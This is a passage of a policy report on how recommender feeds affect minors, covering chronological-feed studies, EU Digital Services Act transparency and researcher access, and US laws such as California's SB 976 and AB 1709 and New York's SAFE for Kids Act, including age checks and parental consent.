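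A chronological feed doesn't always reduce activity. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a political debate in which users saw only leading accounts they had already retweeted. The chronological feed lowered engagement on average but raised it in about a third of the months. It also spread users' attention more evenly among the accounts. No real people switched feeds, but the results suggest that the effect of a chronological feed can vary.

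*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports a more drastic experiment on an Indian video platform similar to TikTok. It replaced the personalised feeds of 2 million users with randomly picked posts and left the feeds of 6 million others unchanged for comparison. This design can separate what people seek out from what an algorithm pushes at them, and the experiment is large enough to detect very small effects. However, the study focused on hateful posts about minorities, not on wellbeing.

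There doesn't seem to be a published experiment of this kind on minors. Results for adults could overstate or understate the effect on them. A 13-year-old who has just joined TikTok follows few accounts, so a chronological feed would be almost empty and might cut her time on the app far more than it cut adults' time on Facebook. Or she might open another app whose feed is still ranked.

### Mosseri's 50 percent

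The largest figure for what happens without ranking comes from Instagram itself. On 10 September 2026, as Australia consulted on a law to make platforms let users turn ranking off, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, told journalists there that engagement can fall by as much as 50 percent on a chronological feed and that satisfaction scores drop sharply (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). He was speaking at the launch of "Algo Confessions", a series in which celebrities discuss how algorithms help them explore their interests (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram Chief warns against eliminating algorithms*). Mosseri also said that creators who rely on the app to reach an audience would suffer.

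The figure is hard to compare with the experiments' results, and both could be correct. "As much as" makes the figure a maximum, and engagement can include likes and comments as well as time, while the 10 percent fall on Instagram in 2020 was an average for time alone. Instagram also now recommends far more posts from strangers than it did then, so removing them would take away more of what people see.

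Mosseri said that brands and publishers overwhelm a chronological feed, so creators "get drowned out, and then your friends get drowned out even more" (Schoon, 2026, *Instagram chief thinks a chronological feed is 'much worse'*). The arithmetic supports this. Suppose a girl follows 40 friends who each post once a week and 10 brands that each post three times a day. She gets about 6 posts a day from friends and 30 from brands, so friends make up only 16 percent of her feed. A platform could fix much of this without predicting anything about her. If it showed at most one post a day from each account, her friends' share would rise to about 36 percent.

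Constantin argues that Instagram is partly responsible for the brands, because its ranked feed rewarded professional accounts for posting so much. Constantin also observes that the outcome Mosseri warns about is the one the Australian bill is meant to produce. Australia's communications minister, Annika Wells, has said that platforms are optimised "for engagement and for attachment, not for well-being" (Hutchinson, 2026, *Australia’s proposed algorithmic opt-out gets pushback*). Someone who holds that view would see a 50 percent fall as a success.

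The drop in satisfaction is a better argument for ranking than the drop in use, because it suggests that people dislike the alternative. The argument would be more persuasive if Meta published the scores by age and over several months. People often dislike a change at first, and a teenager might rate her feed lower in the first week but be sleeping better by the eighth.

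## Can transparency rules make feeds accountable?

Mosseri gave no data to support his figure for chronological feeds, so outsiders can't check it. A transparency rule would make a platform disclose some of what it knows, either to everyone or to a smaller group legally allowed to see more. Legislators like such rules partly because they don't require changes to the feed itself. But a disclosure makes a platform accountable only if someone can understand, check and act on it, and a parent can't do much with the material a regulator needs.

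| Who receives it | What a platform could disclose | What it could reveal about a 15-year-old's feed |
|---|---|---|
| Users and parents | A notice about the main signals and settings | That lingering on a video brings more like it, and how to change that |
| The public | Yearly reports on risks to minors | How many 15-year-olds see a lot of dieting videos |
| Researchers | Records of which posts reached which kinds of user | Whether low mood comes before or after a run of dieting videos |
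| Auditors and regulators | Code, weights, internal experiments and staff documents | Whether the company knew that a change would show her more of them |

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) uses all four, so most of the practical experience comes from Europe. Its heaviest duties fall on "very large" platforms, which reach at least 45 million people in the EU each month. The European Commission, the EU's executive, added Reddit and Roblox to this group in August 2026, according to the legal overview *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026).

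### Notices for users and parents

Article 27 of the DSA makes all but the smallest platforms explain the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. They must name the most important criteria, give the reasons for their relative importance, and tell users how they can change them. In its public explanation, for example, TikTok lists users' interactions, information about the video, and information about the user, such as language and location, and says that interactions, including viewing time, generally count most.

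TikTok's notice is useful because many teenagers don't realise that lingering on a video counts as a response. But it doesn't give the weight of each signal, and every user gets the same notice even though their feeds differ. TikTok could comply fully with Article 27 without telling a girl that a fifth of the videos it showed her last month were about dieting.

A 13-year-old probably wouldn't read a disclosure about how her feed works. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to sign up for an invented social network whose terms required them to hand over their first-born child as payment. About 98 percent missed the clause, and there is little reason to expect a 13-year-old to read more carefully.

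That experiment tested long legal documents, and a short message inside the feed might work better. A platform could tell the girl once a month that dieting videos had risen from 4 to 18 percent of what she watched. It could also send her parents this summary, but the same kind of summary might reveal to a boy's parents that he has been watching videos about coming out. Limiting the parents' version to time spent and settings would avoid this, but then the girl's parents wouldn't learn about the dieting videos.

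### Risk reports and audits

Every year, very large platforms must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including risks to minors and to users' mental wellbeing, and publish the results. Under Article 37 they must also pay an independent auditor to check whether they comply with the act. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless it is fully positive, the platform has a month to set out how it will respond to the auditor's recommendations.

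*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the reports as legalistic, long and often hard to understand. Tech Policy Press, which published the article, built a tool that lets AI assistants search all the reports and cite the relevant pages. If specialist journalists need this kind of help, few parents will get much from reading the reports themselves.

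The reports can still help people who test platforms. In 2024, for example, TikTok said it used "dispersion techniques", a specific claim that Amnesty International could compare with what its own test accounts were shown. Companies' lawyers presumably know that a vaguer report would have been harder to contradict.

An auditor can go further than Amnesty because the law entitles auditors to the company's data and premises. For Article 27, an auditor can check whether the notice lists the signals that the live system uses. Nobody outside X can confirm that the code it has published matches its live system in this way. The risk duties are harder to audit because there is no accepted standard for how many dieting videos are too many for a 15-year-old. The auditor may end up checking whether the company followed a sensible process rather than whether the feed is safe.

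The platform also chooses and pays its auditor, as companies do for their financial accounts. The DSA bars firms from auditing a platform if they recently sold it other services related to the matters audited, and it forbids fees that depend on the result. These precautions are sensible, but an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

A public report that gives only average exposure can hide the children legislators are worried about. Suppose dieting videos make up 1 percent of the feed for 950 out of 1,000 teenagers and 40 percent for the other 50. The average is just under 3 percent, which seems harmless. A separate figure for the most exposed 5 percent would reveal the smaller group. Meta's internal study was informative because it separated teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies from the rest.

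### Public data for researchers

Researchers had lost much of their access before the DSA's provisions took effect. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, recounts that X withdrew its free research API in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, the following year. Boutopoulou, who works for a British taskforce on data access, asks who will be able to tell whether the protections for teenagers in Meta's recent American settlement are working. (The settlement provides for an auditor, whose role comes up in the section on lawsuits.)

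Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to get data. Paragraph 12 covers data that appears on a platform's public interface, such as the likes and comments on a post, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Paragraph 4 covers non-public data, which is more important for studying minors. A public count might show that a dieting video had 2 million views, but not how many of the viewers were 13 or whether the algorithm recommended it to them.

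The duty to share public data has applied since 2023, and each platform has set its own procedure. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) finds that most require a formal application and many impose extensive contracts. Some refuse access because a project doesn't deal exclusively with systemic risks in the EU. The data platforms provide also differ from what ordinary users see, and the platforms decide which formats and historical records to include. For example, a study of minors' feeds could be seriously misleading if a research API left out the kind of post teenagers watch most.

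On 24 October 2025 the Commission announced preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. A preliminary finding is a formal accusation that the company can answer before the Commission decides. Burdensome procedures and tools often left researchers with partial or unreliable data, according to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). The Commission said this hampered research into whether users, including children, see illegal or harmful content (Bloomberg Law, *EU Ramps Up Content Moderation Probes Against Meta, TikTok*, 2025). Both companies disputed the findings (Tar, *TikTok, Meta question EU findings of DSA breaches over researchers, user appeals*, 2025).

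Neither company seems to have resolved its case since. On 30 November 2026 the Commission accepted binding commitments from Meta on how users report illegal content and appeal against removals, but the findings on researcher access remain open (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*). Asked why the Commission had reached no similar agreements in its other investigations, a spokesperson said platforms had not offered strong enough commitments (The Brussels Times, 2026, *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures*). TikTok settled a separate case about its advertising archive in December 2025, but Peers's overview, updated in October 2026, lists no final decision on TikTok's treatment of researchers.

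X is the only company that the Commission has fined under the DSA. In December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million for three breaches, including its failure to give researchers access to data. X has challenged the decision in court but has also submitted a plan to comply. The Commission accepted the plan on 16 July 2026 and gave X six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). The deadline is therefore mid-January 2027, two and a half years after the Commission's preliminary findings against X. Because of this delay, researchers may gain good access to the present system but never be able to study the one that led to the case.

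### Requests for internal data

Applications for non-public data opened much later. The Commission adopted the detailed rules, a delegated act, in July 2025, and the online portal followed in October. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, and request only what they need to study systemic risks in the EU. The regulator in the country where the platform is established decides on each application. For most large platforms, this is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.

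*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes a failed application for TikTok data on paid political content, including posts that users had reported and internal guidelines for enforcing the rules. The team of two computer scientists and a lawyer applied on the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of the regulator's seven criteria.

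Some of the reasons were substantive, such as a weak justification for the data and the period requested. Others seem more procedural. The applicants worked full time at two Dutch universities but failed to prove that they were researchers, because their documents weren't in an official language of the Irish authority. They had applied through the Dutch regulator and expected Dutch law to apply, but the regulator's assessment was only a non-binding opinion. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame. They now advise researchers to treat a request as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start, which will be easier at a rich university than at a small one.

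Other applicants have not done much better. National regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The Commission listed illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features as examples of the topics, and did not mention minors. An official said that week that no researcher had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). In September, regulators had still approved none of the applications, according to Bruns's notes on a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS (*Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, 2026).

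A new procedure is bound to be slow at first, and careful vetting is reasonable for data this sensitive. But applicants must also specify which data they need from a company whose internal records they have never seen, and this problem may not go away with practice. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) raises the same problem. A researcher might ask for videos labelled "dieting" when the company files them under three other names. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data to help applicants, but Weller described the catalogues so far as underdeveloped and highly superficial.

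A successful request could answer questions that audits with invented accounts can't. For example, a platform could supply the weekly share of recommended videos in a few categories for each of 10,000 real accounts of 13- to 15-year-olds, with no names and no list of individual videos. Researchers could then see how common the extreme feeds are and how long they last. According to Bruns's notes, researchers also asked for results from the platforms' own tests of new features on some users. Those might be the most valuable records, because outsiders have published no experiment that turns off ranking for minors, and a platform may already have run one.

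### What regulators can demand

The Commission can order a very large platform to explain how its recommender works and to hand over data and documents, without going through the portal. In January 2025 it ordered X to provide internal documents about its recommender and recent changes to it, and to keep records of further changes until the end of the year. An order like this helps investigators who start work after the feed has changed.

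The TikTok Lite case shows that a duty to assess risks can have quick effects if a regulator is prepared to enforce it. In 2024, TikTok launched the app, which rewarded people for watching videos, in France and Spain without first giving the Commission a risk assessment. The Commission demanded the assessment and threatened to suspend the rewards, and TikTok suspended them itself within days. It later made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU. The missing assessment gave the Commission grounds to act, but the threat to suspend the rewards probably mattered more than anything the assessment would have contained.

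Most of what a regulator sees will stay confidential, so the public has to trust that the regulator is scrutinizing platforms closely enough. Independent researchers are a useful check. If they found that many 13-year-olds were still being shown videos about self-harm, the Commission would have to explain why it had been satisfied.

### Trade secrets, privacy and gaming

Companies object that disclosure would give their work away to competitors. This is a serious concern for a trained model, which may be expensive to build and easy to copy, but a much weaker objection to publishing results, since a rival can't rebuild TikTok's recommender from the share of dieting videos in 13-year-olds' feeds. The DSA lets a platform ask a regulator to amend a request for non-public data if complying would expose confidential information or create a serious security risk, but it must propose another way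 to meet the request.

Privacy is the best objection to giving researchers data. A viewing history can reveal a teenager's illness or sexuality even without a name. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an academic passed data on millions of Facebook users to a political consultancy. TikTok responded to the October 2025 findings by saying that looser safeguards would put the DSA in conflict with the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. The GDPR does require researchers to collect "only what is strictly necessary" for their purpose, as *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) explains.

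The DSA addresses the privacy risk mainly by vetting researchers. Regulators can also monitor how researchers use the data and withdraw access at any time, according to the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*. Weller observed that platforms warned about careless researchers while regularly selling the same data. That casts doubt on the platforms' sincerity but does less to weaken their objection, because a 14-year-old's history would be just as sensitive in a university's hands. Giving researchers aggregated figures, or letting them run analyses on a secure computer without taking the records away, would avoid most of the risk.

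The risk that people will use disclosures to game the system depends mainly on what the platform publishes. A list of words that trigger a spam filter helps spammers immediately. The weights of a value function help them somewhat, although X has published its own. A yearly figure for how much self-harm content reached minors doesn't help them. If details must stay secret, the platform can still show them to an auditor.

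### American bills and Minnesota's law

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 40. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would create one. The National Science Foundation would review proposals from university and nonprofit researchers, and platforms would have to supply the data for approved projects. The bill would also give some legal protection to researchers who collect public data themselves or ask users to donate their records. Senators from both parties announced the bill in December 2021 and first introduced it a year later. It was reintroduced in 2023, but neither chamber voted on it before that Congress ended in January 2025.

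The Filter Bubble Transparency Act would require a platform to tell users if it ranks posts using personal data they did not expressly provide for that purpose, and to let them switch to a version that does not use such data. That version could still use a girl's decision to follow a running club, but not her habit of pausing on dieting videos. The option to switch would probably help her more than the notice.

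The Kids Online Safety Act would require the most disclosure about minors. Platforms would have to explain how their recommenders use minors' personal data and how to opt out. The largest would also have to publish a yearly report, drawing on an independent audit, that covers how many minors use the service, how much time they spend on it and the foreseeable risks to them. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for a package containing this act and the Filter Bubble Transparency Act, but the House did not vote on it. Senators reintroduced the Kids Online Safety Act in May 2025. Congress had passed none of the three bills by the end of that year.

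Minnesota has gone further than Congress. Its Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act, in force since 1 July 2025, requires platforms to publish how they assess content quality and use that assessment in ranking. They must also describe experiments on 1,000 or more users and report certain results, such as changes in how much people view content that breaks the platform's rules. These requirements cover users of all ages, so the overall results could hide a harmful effect on 13-year-olds. Still, the public would learn far more from an account of what happened when a platform changed its ranking than from a list of ranking signals.

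### When disclosure is compelled speech

American disclosure laws face an obstacle that the DSA does not, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts are fairly lenient when a state requires a business to include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in its advertising, a standard from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements. Outside commercial speech, a law that dictates the content of a statement usually has to be narrowly tailored to serve a compelling government interest. Few laws pass this test, which is called strict scrutiny.

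*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California law, AB 587, that required large social media companies to report to the state's attorney general twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how they moderated such content. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment. In its view, a company that explains what it counts as hate speech is giving an opinion on a controversial subject, so the lenient standard did not apply. In February 2025, California agreed not to enforce that part of the law.

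The same court had ruled similarly a few weeks earlier in a case about children. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act required companies to report on whether their services could expose children to harmful content, and to plan how to reduce the risk. The court found that this requirement, too, probably compelled companies to express opinions. The reports would have been confidential, so a disclosure requirement may fail in court even if the public never sees the disclosures. The reasoning seriously threatens the risk reports in the Kids Online Safety Act, which resemble those required by both California's design code and the DSA.

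A court can block a transparency rule even when it requires only figures, not opinions about what is harmful. Section 27005 of California's SB 976, the law on addictive feeds, required platforms to report each year how many minors used their services and how many of those minors' parents had opted out of the restrictions. The district court blocked the duty to disclose the number of minors, and California did not appeal, according to *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Nelson, 2025), the Ninth Circuit's opinion on the rest of the act. The district judge saw no reason why publishing such numbers would make minors use social media less or protect them from harm.

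The judge was probably right that publishing the figures would not in itself make teenagers use Instagram less. But the figures could have helped legislators assess the restriction. If 900,000 out of a million parents consented to a personalised feed, the restriction would protect few children and legislators would need to think again. If only 50,000 did, it would be changing what most of them see. California could try to defend a future reporting duty as a way to evaluate its own law, perhaps by asking for the figures in confidence. For now it has no such reports, so it will be harder for anyone outside the companies to tell how many children the restriction reaches.

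## How do American states restrict personalised feeds for minors?

California and New York go beyond transparency rules, which leave the feed unchanged, by limiting the use of personal data to choose what minors see. California's Senate Bill 976 (SB 976) and New York's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act, both from 2024, require platforms to get a parent's consent before showing a personalised feed to anyone under 18. California's Assembly Bill 1709 (AB 1709), which became law on 10 September 2026, bars such feeds for under-16s even with a parent's consent.

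### The two consent laws

California's SB 976 has so far applied only when a platform actually knows that a user is a minor, so a 14-year-old who gave a false birth date could keep her personalised feed. That should become harder once the state's Attorney General adopts rules on age assurance (estimating or verifying a user's age), which are due by 1 January 2027, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. As passed, SB 976 also limits notifications at night and during school hours and requires platforms to offer parental controls. Courts have blocked parts of the act, but not its restriction on feeds.

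New York's act could not take effect until the state's Attorney General wrote detailed rules. She released the final version on 28 July 2026, and it takes effect on 25 January 2027. In the New York State Senate's *Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids act* (2023), the legislature blames personalised feeds for a "dramatic negative effect" on young people and calls social media ten times more dangerous than other screen time. It makes these claims with much more confidence than the research justifies.

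The act also bans notifications about these feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent consents. It applies only to users who are physically in New York, so a minor from Buffalo could get a personalised feed again while visiting Ohio.

Only platforms that offer an addictive feed as a "significant part" of their service have to comply with the act. The final rules set the threshold at 20 percent of the time that monthly active users spend on the platform, measured over any six-month period, according to Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog. Because this share is calculated across all users, a platform can fall below the threshold even if its teenage users spend most of their time on the personalised feed. Suppose adults account for 90 percent of the time spent on a hobby forum and spend 10 percent of that time on recommended posts, while teenagers account for the rest and spend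 60 percent of theirs on them. The overall share is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 60 = 15 percent, so the forum would not have to comply.

NetChoice, a trade group that has gone to court on behalf of YouTube, Instagram, X and other services, objects that no platform can measure the 20 percent in advance (NetChoice's *New York’s Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime*). The objection is fair for a new service or one that has just redesigned its home page, as Reddit has, but less convincing for an established platform, which can look up how long people spent on each screen over the past six months.

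Penalties under New York's act can reach $5,000 per violation. If a court counted each child as one violation, showing a personalised feed to 10,000 minors without consent could cost a platform $50 million. But the Attorney General can't sue until late July 2027, 180 days after the act takes effect.

### How AB 1709 changed from an account ban to a design rule

AB 1709 began as an attempt to follow Australia, which has a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts. The April 2026 version would have required any platform with an addictive feed to bar under-16s from having accounts and delete their existing ones. Children could still have viewed public pages without logging in. The Assembly passed this version 76–0 on 28 May, according to LegiScan's *CA AB1709* (2026).

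The Trevor Project, which runs a crisis service for LGBTQ young people, objected to the bill, writing that online communities can be life-saving for those without support at home. The constitutional scholar Erwin Chemerinsky argued that the First Amendment ruled out an Australian-style ban. In June the bill's author, Josh Lowenthal, agreed to amendments that the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis sets out in full.

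Under the amendments, a platform may let a 15-year-old keep her account if it gives her no "addictive features". The term covers addictive feeds, autoplay, and anything else the Attorney General adds by regulation. She can post, follow friends and search, but the platform can't use her viewing history to choose videos for her. The April version also listed notifications and endless scrolling, but the amendments dropped both, so a newest-first feed could still scroll until it ran out of posts.

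The amended bill left unclear whether the state must prove that a particular platform's feed leads to compulsive use. According to CalMatters' *AB 1709* (2026), a later version still described the listed features as ones that "foreseeably lead to compulsive use". A platform might argue that this wording requires such proof. The state would presumably reply that the legislature settled the question by putting feeds on the list.

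The Senate passed the bill by 39 votes to 0 on 31 August, after two more rounds of amendments that month. Under the June text, a platform would owe up to $50,000 per affected minor for knowingly breaking the law, ten times New York's figure, and up to $25,000 for breaking it negligently. Lecher (2026) reports in *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court* that Meta, TikTok and Google have sued to block the law before it takes effect in January.

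The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued in July that the amendments had changed little and that the bill was "still a ban on social media access for youth under 16" (EFF's *Amending AB 1709 Doesn’t Fix It* (2026)). That overstates the text, since a 15-year-old may have an account. But the bill could still amount to a ban in practice, because the June text permits platforms to offer accounts without addictive features but doesn't require them to, and a company might find it cheaper to shut out everyone under 16 than to maintain a second version of its app. New York closed off this option by barring platforms from withholding or degrading their service because a minor lacks consent, except as far as they must to comply.

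### The definition of an addictive feed

California and New York define an addictive feed in nearly the same way, as a service, or part of one, that recommends, selects or prioritises several pieces of user-made media for someone "based, in whole or in part," on information associated with that person or their device. The words "in part" make the definition very broad, because it covers even a feed that uses someone's history only to break ties.

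Exemptions are the main limit on what these laws cover. California's appear in the Senate committee's analysis and New York's in the New York State Senate's *Section 1500 Definitions*.

| What the platform uses to choose posts | California, SB 976 | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Information that isn't persistently tied to the user and doesn't concern past interactions with posts | Exempt | Exempt |
| A search | Exempt if the search terms aren't persistently tied to the user | Exempt if posts appear only in response to a specific search |
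| Privacy and accessibility settings, or technical facts about the device | Exempt, as are signals that the user is a minor | Exempt |
| The user's express request for a post or for an account's posts | Exempt unless audio or video plays automatically | Exempt |
| The user's subscription to a page or group | Not mentioned | Exempt |
| Place in an existing series from one source | Exempt unless audio or video plays automatically | Exempt |

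Both states also exempt private messages and anything a platform must do to comply with the act. The June text of AB 1709 copies California's exemptions almost word for word.

Neither definition mentions machine learning, engagement or the goal of the ranking. A feed that followed a simple, published rule, such as showing each child more posts on whatever subject they watched the day before, would still count as an addictive feed. A feed ranked by a neural network that nobody could interpret would not count if it showed the whole country the same list. The laws therefore restrict personalisation and do little about opacity, although many of the most opaque feeds are also personalised.

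### Five feeds under the three laws

The table shows how the definitions apply to five common feeds, using the June text for AB 1709. The entries are for platforms large enough for the law to cover, where no parent has consented.

| Feed | SB 976 (under 18) | SAFE for Kids Act (under 18) | AB 1709 (under 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok's For You | Barred without consent | Barred without consent | Barred |
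| Newest posts from followed accounts | Allowed if nothing autoplays | Allowed | Allowed if nothing autoplays |
| One subreddit sorted by votes | Probably allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed, without autoplay |
| Search results | Unclear if the platform saves searches | Allowed, but unclear if personalised | Unclear if the platform saves searches |
| A most-popular list identical for everyone | Allowed | Allowed, on the wording of the act | Allowed if nothing autoplays |

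TikTok's For You feed ranks videos by what the viewer has watched, liked and skipped, so it is an addictive feed under all three laws. Discarding the viewer's identity after each visit wouldn't change this, because the exemption for temporary information doesn't cover information about earlier interactions with posts, including the viewer's last five swipes.

A newest-first feed still uses personal data, because the platform has to know which accounts a minor follows. The exemption for requested accounts covers such a feed in both states. In California, though, a feed of videos from followed accounts could lose the exemption merely because the videos play automatically. The definition leaves open whether this includes videos that start when a user swipes to them, as they do in most short-video apps. In both states, the feed would become an addictive feed if the platform moved a friend's posts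 to the top because the minor opens them most often. The platform could legally show the same order if the minor asked for that friend's posts to come first.

A subreddit sorted by votes looks the same to every visitor. When a girl opens r/running, Reddit uses her request to choose the page but no information about her to order the posts, so the list probably doesn't meet the basic definition. Reddit's older home page, which combined posts from all the communities a person had joined, is harder to classify. New York exempts posts shared to a group the user has subscribed to. California exempts requested posts and posts by requested authors but doesn't mention groups. In California, Reddit could argue that joining r/running is an express request for what people post there, and a court might agree. In either state, Reddit would lose the argument if it ordered those posts by predicting what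 she would enjoy, as it does in its newer feeds.

A search for "marathon training" is a clear request, and both states try to exempt its results. But California's exemption covers only search terms that aren't persistently associated with the user, and many apps keep a search history. It isn't clear whether an app that saves a search loses the exemption for the results it shows immediately. New York's exemption requires that posts appear "only in response to" the search. If TikTok put dieting videos first because the girl had watched dieting videos before, it would be responding to more than her search, although TikTok could argue that the search prompted the list.

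A list of the day's most popular posts uses no information about the viewer, so it falls outside both definitions. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) reads the act this way in its *Comments to the OAG's office*, which describes minors as limited to chronological posts from people they follow or "feeds of generally popular material". The Attorney General describes the limits more narrowly. According to her release, quoted in Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect*, minors without a parent's consent will see only posts from accounts they "follow or otherwise select". The statute supports the NYCLU's reading. It is less clear whether a list of what is popular in Brooklyn would fall outside the definitions, because the platform would need the viewer's location and might store it.

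The permitted feeds are not necessarily safer. A popular list could show the same dieting video to every 15-year-old in the state. Saffari and Pierri found that search was the main route to harmful videos for their test accounts on TikTok. Platforms may still filter what minors see. New York's act protects good-faith removal of objectionable material, and California lets a platform use a signal that a user is a minor.

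### Age assurance in New York

New York's act bars platforms from showing anyone an addictive feed until they have checked that the user is an adult or a parent has consented. The final rules let platforms choose among three kinds of check, according to ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026). Age estimation uses a physical or behavioural characteristic, captured for instance in a selfie or voice recording. Age inference uses verified information, such as a long-used email address or activity on the platform. Age verification uses identification or official records. PoliticsNY's *Hochul and AG James announce final rules for legislation restricting social media* (2026) lists cross-checking email addresses and phone numbers as another accepted method.

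Each age-check method has to meet limits on how often it mistakes a minor for an adult. According to Biometric Update, the limit is 0.1 percent for children up to 7, 1 percent for ages 8 to 13, 2 percent for ages 14 and 15, 8 percent at 16, and 15 percent at 17. Allowing more errors for older teenagers makes sense because it is hard to tell from a face whether someone turns 18 this month or next, and the mistake matters less at 17 than at 12.

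These limits apply to each method separately, which could matter if a platform offers several. For example, a 17-year-old who fails a selfie check might be allowed to try an email check. If each has a 15 percent error rate and the errors are unrelated, the chance that she wrongly passes at least one is 1 − 0.85 × 0.85, or about 28 percent. The limits also exclude people who refuse to provide data and checks that produce no clear answer. A method could therefore meet the limits by giving no clear answer in hard cases, although testers must record how often that happens.

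An accredited outside body has to test and certify every method of checking age each year. The tests cover mistakes about adults as well as minors, the security and deletion of data, and attempts to cheat, of which a method must detect at least 98 percent. A laboratory can only try the tricks it knows about, so more than 2 percent of teenagers' attempts will probably succeed once they share tricks that work.

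Certification may also be a bottleneck. In *Implementation of the New York SAFE for Kids Act* (2026), the Age Check Certification Scheme, a British certifier, says it was the only accredited body then offering certification against the two international standards named in the draft rules. It advised new applicants to apply within 30 days of publication and couldn't guarantee to finish later applications before the law took effect. NetChoice complains that the companies praising the rules profit from the services the rules require. They do, and that is a reason for the state to check the certifiers' results, but it doesn't make the tests inaccurate.

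At least one age-check method and one way to appeal must work without a government ID. This helps adults who have no driving licence or don't want to show one to TikTok. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI) (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, had urged the state to balance accuracy against availability because some methods have high error rates. If a selfie check estimates an adult's age as 17, she will lose her personalised feed until another method or an appeal corrects the mistake.

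The act requires a platform to delete information collected for an age check immediately after the attempt, and to use it for nothing else, unless the platform needs it to comply with another law or regulation. The rules themselves create some of these needs. Inside Privacy reports that platforms must keep records for at least five years, including the user's age status and the method and date of the check. Its list also includes "information collected for compliance with these requirements", which could be read to cover much more. A platform should be able to delete a user's selfie and keep a note that the check took place. The state would reassure more people if it confirmed that this is enough.

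### The privacy objection

NetChoice argues that to screen out minors, "every user must first hand over sensitive identifying information", which creates a new target for hackers and a new way to track people. EFF makes a similar case against AB 1709 on behalf of all Californians. The objection is serious, because a law meant to reduce the use of children's data could lead platforms to collect more data about everybody, including face scans, which people can't easily change after a leak as they can a password.

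New York's act requires an age check only for personalised feeds, not for every user, so an adult who is content with a newest-first feed doesn't need to prove her age. EPIC (2025) relied on this point in its reply. It asked New York to make platforms turn off addictive feeds and night-time notifications for all users by default, and to check someone's age only when that person asks to turn them on.

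EPIC's approach would reduce the number of checks, though perhaps not by much. About three quarters of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X were already using the ranked feed. If the same share of one million New York users asked for theirs back, a platform would still have to check 750,000 people. It could check many of them using data it already has, such as a record that an account is 15 years old. That avoids a new selfie but rewards the company for having kept a detailed profile.

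AB 1709 relies first on an age signal from the user's device. Under a separate California law, the Digital Age Assurance Act, a parent who sets up a child's device can enter an age range, which the operating system passes to apps. According to the Senate committee's analysis, a platform that receives no signal uses the age check required by SB 976. The signal reveals very little about the user, and a family needs to enter the age range only once. But the signal depends entirely on what the parent entered, and it is wrong when a 12-year-old borrows her mother's tablet.

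### Consent, default settings and bans

New York's parental consent rules leave the decision about personalised feeds to families and are meant to make it a real choice. According to ZwillGen, a platform must first tell the minor that the law requires parental consent and get the minor's agreement to contact a parent. It must then tell the parent that the child can use the service without the personalised feed. The platform must provide instructions in at least the state's 12 most common languages. Consenting gives a parent no new access to the child's account.

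The weakness of parental consent is that parents know little about what they are approving. A mother may give in to her daughter's repeated requests for the feed without learning that a tenth of it was about dieting last month. Whether parents consent also has little to do with the child's risk. Attentive parents may refuse a feed that was doing no harm, and parents who agree to everything may allow one that is keeping their child awake. For a gay teenager with hostile parents, even asking might be risky, although New York at least lets him decide whether to ask.

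A default setting requires less effort from families. If personalisation is off until someone turns it on, children are protected even if their parents never read the email about it. New York's law works this way for minors, and the setting can be changed only with parental consent. A default that a 14-year-old could change herself would be much weaker, especially if the app reminded her of the option every day. A right to opt out of a feed that starts out personalised is weaker still, because it mostly helps users who already suspect a problem.

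A ban removes the burden on parents and the platform's incentive to pester them for consent. It also treats every 15-year-old alike. AB 1709 restricts the feeds that under-16s receive, not who sees their posts, so a 15-year-old musician in California could still have her songs recommended to adults. But she couldn't have other musicians recommended to her based on what she had liked, even if her parents thought the recommendations were good for her. When she turned 16, SB 976 would apply instead, and she would need her parents' consent to get a personalised feed until she was 18.

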